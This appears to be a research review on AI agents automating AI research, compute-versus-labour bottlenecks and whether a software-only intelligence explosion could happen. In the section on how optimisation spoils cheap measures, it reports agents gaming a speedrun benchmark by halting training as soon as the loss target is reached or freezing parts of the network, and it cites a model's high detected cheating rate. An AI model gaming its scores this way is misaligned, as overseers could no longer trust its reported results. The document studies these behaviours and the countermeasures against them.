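Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise its score on a set of AI research tasks, with a fixed budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new version's solutions do better on data the research agent could not see.

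Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The original agent always refined its best solution so far. The final version switches between five strategies and regularly returns to the best solution using a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments.

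Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. The final version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. AIDE² changes the code around a language model but not the model itself, so these tests measure transfer to new tasks rather than to larger models.

Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, tried to save compute by stopping bad runs early. Every 30 seconds, their system fits a curve to the loss so far and predicts the loss at five minutes. If the prediction is clearly worse than the best result on record, the system ends the run. They report that it stopped 54% of runs, after 38% of the allotted time on average, and that this allowed 1.35 times as many experiments per hour.

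These numbers are inconsistent. By the paper's formula, stopping that many runs that early should allow about 1.5 times as many experiments. But the main comparison lists 101 runs in about eight hours, only slightly more than the 96 five-minute runs that would fit without early stopping. The paper also describes its agent as a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has not released. It reports no tests on other tasks or larger models. Early stopping may well be useful in this loop, but the older work on successive halving provides much better evidence for it.

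### How optimization spoils a cheap measure

The more an agent optimizes a score that takes little compute to calculate, the less well that score measures real quality. This happens in several ways, which need different remedies.

Luck is the simplest explanation for an agent's reported gains. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The first has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. These chances add up to about six, so the agent will keep about that many useless changes and report steady progress. Because of the winner's curse, its final best score will be better than the true value by about three standard deviations of the noise.

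Karpathy found that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next. In the $10,000 speedrun tests, the apparent progress of two older models disappeared entirely in repeat runs. The agents in InnovationEval reported only the best of their repeat runs, which increases the effect of luck on the result, instead of averaging them, which corrects for it.

Averaging doesn't help if the agent has fitted its changes to one validation set. Hundreds of decisions based on the same text can favour changes that improve results on that text and little else. The remedy is a second validation set that never influences any decision. Testing on it adds little compute, because scoring a finished model takes much less than training it.

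Agents can also raise the score in ways that defeat its purpose. In the speedrun, some stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, or froze part of the network just before it did. Agents' attempts to cheat forced changes to earlier versions of the test, and the timer and the loss calculation are now in files that agents can't edit. According to R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two agents in InnovationEval, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.

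| Counter-measure | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the best candidates again | The first score had been too high for 19 of 23, with an average difference of 0.4 points across all 23 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Final tests hidden from the agents | Lead over the developer's model was 0.3 points, instead of 0.8 on the visible tests | Zhou and colleagues |
| Comparing methods at similar training times and excluding gains from reruns | Best result fell from 35% of the target gain to 15% | Owen and Bye |
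| Choosing agents by their scores on hidden data | Gaming on a new kind of task fell from 55% to 32% | Srikanth and colleagues |
| Penalising suspiciously high scores | Never changed which candidate the agent chose | Srikanth and colleagues |

The Athanor results suggest that ordinary precautions can limit the effects of luck and overfitting. After 255 full evaluations on the visible tests, the agents' model had a lead only half a point smaller on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

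The fall in gaming is harder to interpret. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to write faster routines for AI chips, then checked whether the speedups survived inside real training programs. They had only 38 cases, so the difference between the final agent's 32% and the human-built agent's 39% is just three cases. They also don't know which rewrites reduced the gaming. The penalty for high scores wasn't responsible, because it lowered all the top scores without changing their order.

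### Compute, ideas or judgement

Compute doesn't seem to have been the main constraint on most of these tasks. One of the speedrun's leading human contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out a project from idea to finished paper, also concludes that compute was not the bottleneck.

The Athanor records show how agents can run short of ideas. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same collection of worked solutions as their main source of training data. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets. Two later attempts to use different data scored lower, and the agents dropped them. The score reached about 60 after $2,400. The agents spent about $8,000 more to gain the last six points, largely on refining and merging variants of one recipe. Four copies of the same language model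 tend to start with the same idea, so adding copies increases the number of experiments much faster than the variety of ideas.

Athanor's agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, and jobs occupied the chips for 93% of the available hours. More chips would have made the project faster but would have done less to broaden it.

Having good ideas was not enough either, because agents sometimes tested them poorly. In InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 probably knew the winning method and abandoned it after a few bad experiments. A lab that screens ideas with agents will lose some of its best ones this way, even if the small-scale test is accurate. Athanor's agents never compared two data sources while holding everything else constant. One noticed that some answers in its training data looked like noise and planned a filter, but never ran it. In the speedrun comparison, models differed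 widely in whether they estimated noise, repeated their tests and checked which part of a change had helped.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving their agents human researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results. When a problem has a clear benchmark and half-hour experiments can make progress on it, agents' ideas may already be as good as those of experienced researchers.

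These shortages could also ease quickly. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same trend across METR's evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. As agents' ideas and judgement improve, compute is more likely to become the limit.

Cost already limited one experiment in AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents, which is necessary for the gains to compound. They ran the outer loop three times with an improved agent and three times with the human-built one. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and individual runs varied too much to show which agent was better. Settling the question would have taken many more runs, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

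The tasks in these studies were also designed to need relatively little compute, so the results provide little evidence about research that needs large runs. OpenRSI, a group building a benchmark for AI research agents, plans a pretraining task that covers models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters and takes 18,432 H100-hours per attempt. One attempt would use about six times the compute of the entire Athanor project, even though these models are far smaller than frontier models.

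## Whether more research labour can replace compute

The fourth premise of the case for small-scale experiments is that the amount of work still needing full-scale runs is small or shrinking. If it is neither, a lab with a million excellent AI researchers will still spend most of its time waiting for compute. Economists similarly ask how much a factory can increase its output by hiring more workers without buying more machines.

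### A formula for the bottleneck

The economists' usual tool is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is research compute, and L is cognitive labour, whether from people or AI systems. All three are multiples of today's level, so each equals 1 today. The constant α is the percentage by which 1% more compute would raise the pace today.

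The exponent ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If ρ is above 0, so that σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, and the pace approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) · K. With α = 0.5 and today's compute, that ceiling is about 6 times today's pace at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

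| Research labour (today = 1) | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

The columns are close together at first. With ten times the labour, a lab could hardly tell which one it was in.

Epoch AI has used a ρ of −0.4 to argue that a software-only intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. That figure comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing. According to Davidson's note for Forethought, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

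These ceilings are just as sensitive to α, which Davidson sets at 0.5 for simplicity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company gets the most research it can for its money, an input's effect on research equals its share of the spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. That suggests an α of about two-thirds, which lowers the ceilings from 6 and 32 to 2.8 and 7.6. Spending shares are only a rough guide, though, because companies can't always hire the researchers they want.

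The ceiling is also proportional to K, so a lab that moves half its experiment chips to running automated researchers halves its ceiling. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it can't grow that much again without using the whole budget.

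### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. How far companies shifted towards compute in response should show how well compute replaces labour:

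ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0, companies buy the same compute per employee as before. If σ is 1 they buy ten times as much, and if it is 2.58 they buy about 380 times as much.

The estimate from this equation was 2.58. Companies increased their compute per employee by far more than the price fell, which suggests that the two inputs are strong substitutes and that there is no ceiling.

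The second version of the estimate counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It defines their number as

x · (research compute / training compute)

where x reflects how well a lab can extrapolate from smaller runs. If runs at a thousandth of frontier size are informative enough, x is 1,000. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive, because frontier training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies went on paying for them anyway, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra near-frontier experiments.

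The two versions differ on whether small experiments keep their value as frontier models use more compute. In the first, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP is as useful to a company training models with 10²⁶ FLOP as to one training with 10²³. In the second, it is worth a thousandth as much to the company training with 10²⁶. The same spending records therefore support opposite conclusions under different assumptions about the fidelity of small experiments, and those assumptions can't be tested with the records.

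Even in the second version, AI researchers could ease the compute bottleneck by learning more from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, and a fixed x is absorbed into the constant, so the estimate would be the same whether x was 1 or 1,000. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from runs a tenth of the size, the lab could run ten times as many usable experiments on the same chips, and progress could speed up as much as tenfold even with σ still at zero.

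#### Problems with the data

Research compute is the least reliable of the figures. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The assumed ratio fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, apart from any change in x. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices, and the almost perfect statistical fit is mostly an artefact.

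The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI, because Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took less than a tenth of the company's R&D compute spending that year. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if it changed over time. The headcounts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu report that the results are qualitatively similar when they vary the method. In the first version, σ is 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for the years from 2020. But calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. With α = 0.5, a σ of 0.89 would mean a ceiling of about 330 times today's pace, which is closer to no ceiling than to the factory estimates. The second version's estimates range from −0.77 to 0.13.

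If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged, but σ changed. This counts against the first version but doesn't establish the second, since both could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Why research may be less constrained than a factory

Forethought's Davidson gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that the factory estimates come from settings where labour per machine varied by about a factor of two, while AI labour could grow by several orders of magnitude. Economists also find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, possibly because companies reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

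The factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. They were only guessing, but they know how much time they spend waiting for experiments.

A factory also has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, designing a better one or stopping a bad one early. There is good evidence for this part of the argument. Small runs became much better at ranking datasets when Patel, Reddy and colleagues changed how they scored tiny models, and when Wang, Wu and colleagues used very low learning rates. In both cases labour replaced compute, because people got more information out of an experiment by thinking about it. These improvements would count as increases in x in Whitfill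 and Wu's second version. But both studies concerned the choice of training data and used models far below frontier size.

#### Whether better algorithms create room for more tests

Davidson argues that more efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, but this argument doesn't work in the second version of the estimate. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the frontier run and the experiments equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. A lab could avoid this by keeping its target fixed. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, it could train ten models as capable as today's best with the compute that one takes now. It would learn a lot about models like today's, but would still have to find out whether the lessons applied to the next generation.

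#### One route or all of them

In the production formula, the scarcest input limits progress. Davidson objects that there are many routes to better AI, including small experiments, better software around the model, and AI-generated training data, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of them.

That holds if the routes are alternatives, but not if a lab needs progress on several of them at once. Cunningham and colleagues analyse a case where training compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half the compute, cutting one to zero only doubles efficiency. They expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes a lot, as with new architectures. Progress would then speed up at first and slow once the process that AI can improve uses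 little of the remaining compute.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He reaches this range partly by working backwards from how much unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress. He finds a limit below 10-fold implausible and a limit below 30-fold somewhat implausible, but accepts that a sceptic could disagree. He estimates a 10–40% chance that AI software improves training efficiency 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

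### Whether near-frontier experiments were ever the bottleneck

Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates that support the claim about scarcity. The compute used to train leading models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, while the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If both rates apply to the same years, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips could perform has fallen by a sixth to a third each year.

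Josephson replied that "small" experiments have grown too, and now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running at full speed for a week perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the compute that trained Chinchilla in 2022. On this view, progress continued because mid-sized experiments grew along with the frontier, not because researchers learned to manage with tiny ones. This matters less if the stock of chips is fixed, because frontier runs would also stop growing and a mid-sized experiment would no longer lose value each year.

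The claim that progress did not slow is also less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If old inventions became more valuable as compute grew, their gains could have hidden a slowdown in new discoveries. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem with historical estimates in general. Software and compute improved together, so an analyst can easily credit software with gains that depended on more chips.

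Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, so it offers a partial test of whether research labour can replace compute. Josephson notes that its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. This shows that ingenuity can replace compute in the final training run. It doesn't show that the ideas took little compute to find, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design was one of the more compute-intensive innovations on Barnett's list.

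### What counts as the starting point

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to calibrating the formula by assuming that compute and labour matter about equally today and measuring the ceiling from there. If the baseline were instead a lab with today's chips and one slow researcher, a ρ of −0.4 would imply that billions of superhuman researchers could never work more than about six times as fast as that one person, yet ordinary human teams already do much better.

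Greenblatt adds that the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, they could hardly have grown at such different rates without one of them becoming useless. With ρ = −0.4 and both inputs in balance today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 0.6%. Strong complementarity also implies that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share is growing.

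Davidson defends using today as the starting point. AI companies pay very high salaries and their researchers constantly ask for more compute, so more of either input would still be worth something. But he accepts that the history counts heavily against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. The history counts less against the version with near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude and a company has to buy more compute every year just to keep it constant.

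Greenblatt argues against the near-frontier version by imagining a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson replies that such a company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers want more than they have. But he concedes that the slow company could still use extra chips for automated searches, and considers this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version.

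The thought experiment makes a ceiling just above today's pace hard to believe. It is much weaker evidence against a ceiling 30 or 100 times higher, because the benefits of better researchers could run out somewhere between today's staff and superhuman ones.

### How much research has to be large

The ceiling from Amdahl's law, 1/*f*, doesn't depend on ρ. It is 5 times today's pace if full-scale runs have to take 20% of research compute, and 20 times if they have to take 5%. A lab could estimate the share *f* from its own records, but not ρ.

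Outsiders have only indirect evidence, from the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, that is similar to OpenAI's 10%. If everything except the final runs became free, and each advance still needed the same amount of final training, the same compute budget could produce at most about 10 times as many advances at OpenAI, 8 times as many at Z.ai and 4 times as many at MiniMax.

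The true *f* could be higher, because some of the other 90% also goes to large runs that confirm whether an idea works. It could also be lower, because one large run can test many ideas together, as Karpathy did when he applied 20 changes at once. No public data breaks down experiments by size. Cunningham and colleagues list the composition of experimental compute among the missing data, and they found nothing on how much compute labs use to run AI researchers.

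Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed about how far many small experiments could replace large ones, and noted that some algorithms work only at large scale. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has said that labs have to keep training big models, partly to learn things that smaller ones don't reveal. A lab that optimises at small scale for years may find that its improvements no longer carry over to larger models.

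More labour can also reduce *f* by reducing the number of full-scale runs that fail. Suppose an advance takes 100 units of compute, including 20 for four full-scale tests, and only one of the four ideas succeeds. If better judgement raised the success rate to one in two, the lab would need only two tests, and the ceiling would rise from 5 times today's pace to 10 times. Perfect judgement would raise it to 20 times. To go higher, the lab would have to test several ideas in each run or find a reliable substitute for full-scale runs.

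### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be a randomised trial in which a lab gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compares their progress. Whitfill and Wu planned trials of this kind in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A lab could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

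The survey could measure how much each input matters now, but not whether there is a ceiling. With α = 0.5, doubling labour speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is 0, which implies no ceiling, and by 38% if ρ is −0.4, which implies a sixfold ceiling. No manager's guess is precise enough to tell these apart. A hundredfold increase in labour would easily do so, because the pace would rise 10-fold if ρ is 0 but only 3.9-fold if ρ is −0.4. Only AI labour can be varied that much at a reasonable price.

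In such a trial, a lab that ran 100 copies of one agent might see little benefit because the copies tend to have the same ideas, as in Athanor. The lab could then wrongly blame a shortage of compute. It would also have to test the winning ideas on much larger models. Otherwise the trial would measure how well labour replaces compute in improving small models, which is a different and probably easier task.

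A lab could also study fidelity directly by training models with many past innovations and failures at several sizes, then counting how often the small runs would have led researchers to pick the right ones. This would show how large x is, but testing at frontier scale would require compute that only a few companies have.

No company seems to have published results from any of these. Forecasters often assume an answer instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute rather than labour limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers but leaves the compute needed for experiments to future work.

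The nearest thing to new evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lorica reports found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against a very low ceiling on the speed-up, such as the factor of 2 implied by a ρ of −1, but it is only weak evidence about other values of ρ. Doubling the pace of research takes 4 times the labour if ρ is 0 and about 5 times if ρ is −0.4. Nobody has measured Anthropic's effective labour closely enough to distinguish these two cases, and the estimated speed-up falls from 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

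The difference should become easier to see as AI labour grows. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in a single summer. If labour keeps growing at a similar rate while compute grows more slowly, a ceiling of 6 would soon show up as a slowdown inside the companies, though outsiders might not learn of it. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss the case for making the companies' data public. The most useful data would show how each lab divides its experiments by size and how often a large run has overturned the result of a small one.

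## Whether cheap experiments could sustain a software-only intelligence explosion

A lab that automates its researchers makes faster progress, but the pace may then level off or fall as ideas get harder to find. A software-only intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising on the same chips, and the fifth premise of the case for cheap experiments is that it will.

### Why the loop speeds up or dies away

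Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with an imaginary lab in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The lab has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and every doubling of AI software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, so the lab has two researchers after two months. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows down, because two researchers need 3 months for the 6 papers and four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18.

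If the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them would fit into eight months. In reality, progress would slow as software approached its physical limits, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of the first AI systems that can replace human researchers.

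The parameter r measures the returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, they take about 41, 55 and 74 days. Although progress is slowing in that case, efficiency still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

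Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which makes r about 1.07. The table also includes other estimates that Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson collected.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
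|---|---|---|
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, mainly running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Eth and Davidson put r for AI software as a whole at 1 to 4, because most of these estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining. They then halve the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, since past researchers had more compute for experiments every year.

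They also argue that an explosion is more likely in practice than these numbers suggest, because companies will keep buying chips. This doesn't follow, because steady exponential growth in hardware speeds up progress, but progress keeps accelerating only if the software loop is strong enough by itself or if AI also speeds up the growth in chip production.

### Where experiments enter the loop

A small extension of the production formula shows how cheap experiments affect the loop. Let ρ be 0, so that there is no ceiling, and let γ be the weight of labour in research and 1 − γ the weight of experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The number of useful experiments it can run rises by a factor of 2^e, where e is the share of each efficiency gain that makes experiments cheaper. Progress then accelerates if

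r · [γ + e(1 − γ)] > 1

where r now measures the returns to labour and experiments together. The table uses r = 1.5 and γ = 0.6, and assumes that researchers working in parallel do not duplicate each other's work.

| e | r · [γ + e(1 − γ)] | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 5% longer | 12.4 months |
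| 1/6 | 1.0 | The same | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 9% shorter | 6.8 months |
| 1 | 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4.4 months |

The loop dies away at e = 0 and accelerates when e is above 1/6. But the first 1,000-fold gain takes only a few months longer at e = 0 than at e = 1/6.

The value of e depends on whether better algorithms let the lab run more tests with the same compute. If the lab can learn everything it needs from models of a fixed ability, e is 1. If each test has to use a fixed fraction of the compute in the lab's largest training run, and that run still fills the same chips for the same number of weeks, e is 0. It could even be negative, because better AI systems work on longer tasks, and testing a training method for week-long tasks may take far more compute than testing one for minute-long tasks.

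Small experiments therefore aren't enough on their own to satisfy the condition. A lab whose tests take a thousandth of a full run's compute will progress faster than one whose tests take a tenth, but if those fractions never change, e is 0 for both. Small experiments help sustain the loop only if the fraction keeps shrinking as software improves.

The compute needed for a useful experiment may not have to shrink very fast. At e = 1/6, it has to fall by about a third with each tenfold gain in efficiency, or by a factor of about 3 over a 1,000-fold gain. Researchers have found much larger savings in experiments that choose training data, in some cases just by scoring small models differently. We don't know whether they could find similar savings in experiments on new architectures or reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have measured e.

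#### Cheap experiments in the past

There is a complication, because researchers have to estimate r from history. If better algorithms made experiments cheaper in the past as well, some past progress came from the extra experiments. Counting those experiments as research effort lowers r. In this simple model, if e stays the same as it was in the past, a higher e strengthens the loop by exactly as much as it lowers the estimate of r, and e drops out of the condition altogether. What remains, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale, is

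growth of efficiency > growth of labour + ((1 − γ)/γ) · growth of experiment compute

Suppose research staff grew 2.36-fold a year, the figure used in Tadepalli's estimate, and experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips. At γ = 0.6, the loop would accelerate on fixed hardware only if software efficiency had improved more than 5.2-fold a year. Published central estimates of this improvement for pretraining range from 3-fold to about 16-fold a year, according to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI.

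The historical record already includes the contribution of small experiments, so their past success is not by itself a reason to expect an explosion. They would change the outcome if AI researchers reduced the compute needed for experiments faster than human researchers did. This is possible, given how much analysis AI labour could devote to each run, but past success with small experiments is only indirect evidence for it.

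#### How much weight labour has

The result also depends heavily on γ. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, asked AI researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of the compute. The researchers said about 40%, which implies a weight of only 0.22 for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55. The spending shares that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest about a third.

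| Weight of labour, γ | e needed if r = 1.5 | Yearly efficiency gain needed if e stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (interviews) | None | 3.3-fold |
| 0.6 (example) | 0.17 | 5.2-fold |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's model) | 0.26 | 6.3-fold |
| 0.33 (spending shares) | 0.5 | 26-fold |

These calculations are also optimistic because they assume ρ = 0. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, labour matters less and less as it becomes abundant, and the condition approaches r · e > 1. At r = 1.5, e would then have to exceed two-thirds, whatever γ is today.

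Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could also move to work that needs little compute, such as better prompts, short fine-tuning runs and software that lets models use tools. At the extreme, they might abandon machine learning for explicitly designed systems that need no training. But a lab with fixed hardware loses a source of easy ideas. In the past, every large increase in compute let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, which nobody had explored before.

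### Progress that came from larger training runs

Ho separately objects that estimates of r treat efficiency gains as the result of research, even though some of those gains appeared only because companies trained larger models. Crediting research with all of them overstates r.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a new architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company discovers it and then builds much larger data centres, the growing gain looks like software progress. During a software-only explosion, there would be no larger data centres, so the gain wouldn't grow in this way. Even if a lab could use small runs to predict perfectly that an idea will be valuable at 10²⁵ FLOP, a lab that can train only at 10²² FLOP would get only the gain at that size.

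Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each new recipe with the one they used only a year or so earlier. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company would report a 3.3-fold gain. To measure the gain without extra training compute, it should have tested the new recipe at the 2025 scale. If the new recipe with 10²⁵ FLOP matched the old recipe with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that gain would be 2.5-fold.

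Even this correction could determine whether progress accelerates. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is 24% smaller than a 3.3-fold one. Reducing r by 24% lowers it from 1.5 to 1.14, which raises the e needed for acceleration from 0.17 to 0.69 at γ = 0.6. Companies could measure the correction by training each new recipe once at the previous year's scale, and Davidson asks them to publish the results.

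Ho also thinks earlier work underestimated r in another way. Many estimates assumed that software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, while Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that roughly doubles the rate. With both corrections, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible. A lab with fixed training compute would need either many ideas that work at every scale or a few that work extremely well at the scale it has. Ho suspects such ideas are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already.

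The objection applies less clearly to better training data. Ho observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and better data explains this more naturally than scale-dependent algorithms do. Better reinforcement learning tasks could therefore conceivably drive an intelligence explosion, although some data improvements may also depend on scale.

### The time needed to train a successor

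A lab can run a small experiment in minutes, but it has to train a new model to get a better AI researcher. Pretraining the largest models takes months. If each generation of models took two months, the lab would get only six a year, however quickly it chose its ideas.

Eth and Davidson expect labs to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and algorithms then become 30 times as efficient. The lab could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If it did this every time, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and all the runs together, however many there were, would take at most three months.

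The lab gives up about a third of each gain, on a logarithmic scale, to achieve this. It also needs large gains between generations. If efficiency improved only threefold, cutting the next run to a third of its length would use up the entire gain. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Between full runs, labs could also improve their AI researchers through fine-tuning and better software around the model.

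### Forecasts

Davidson and Houlden turned these considerations into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They ran simulations with many combinations of three main assumptions:

- Software progress initially speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
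- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year. In about 20%, ten years of progress did. Half of the progress in this baseline comes from hardware and half from software, so matching three years of it with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

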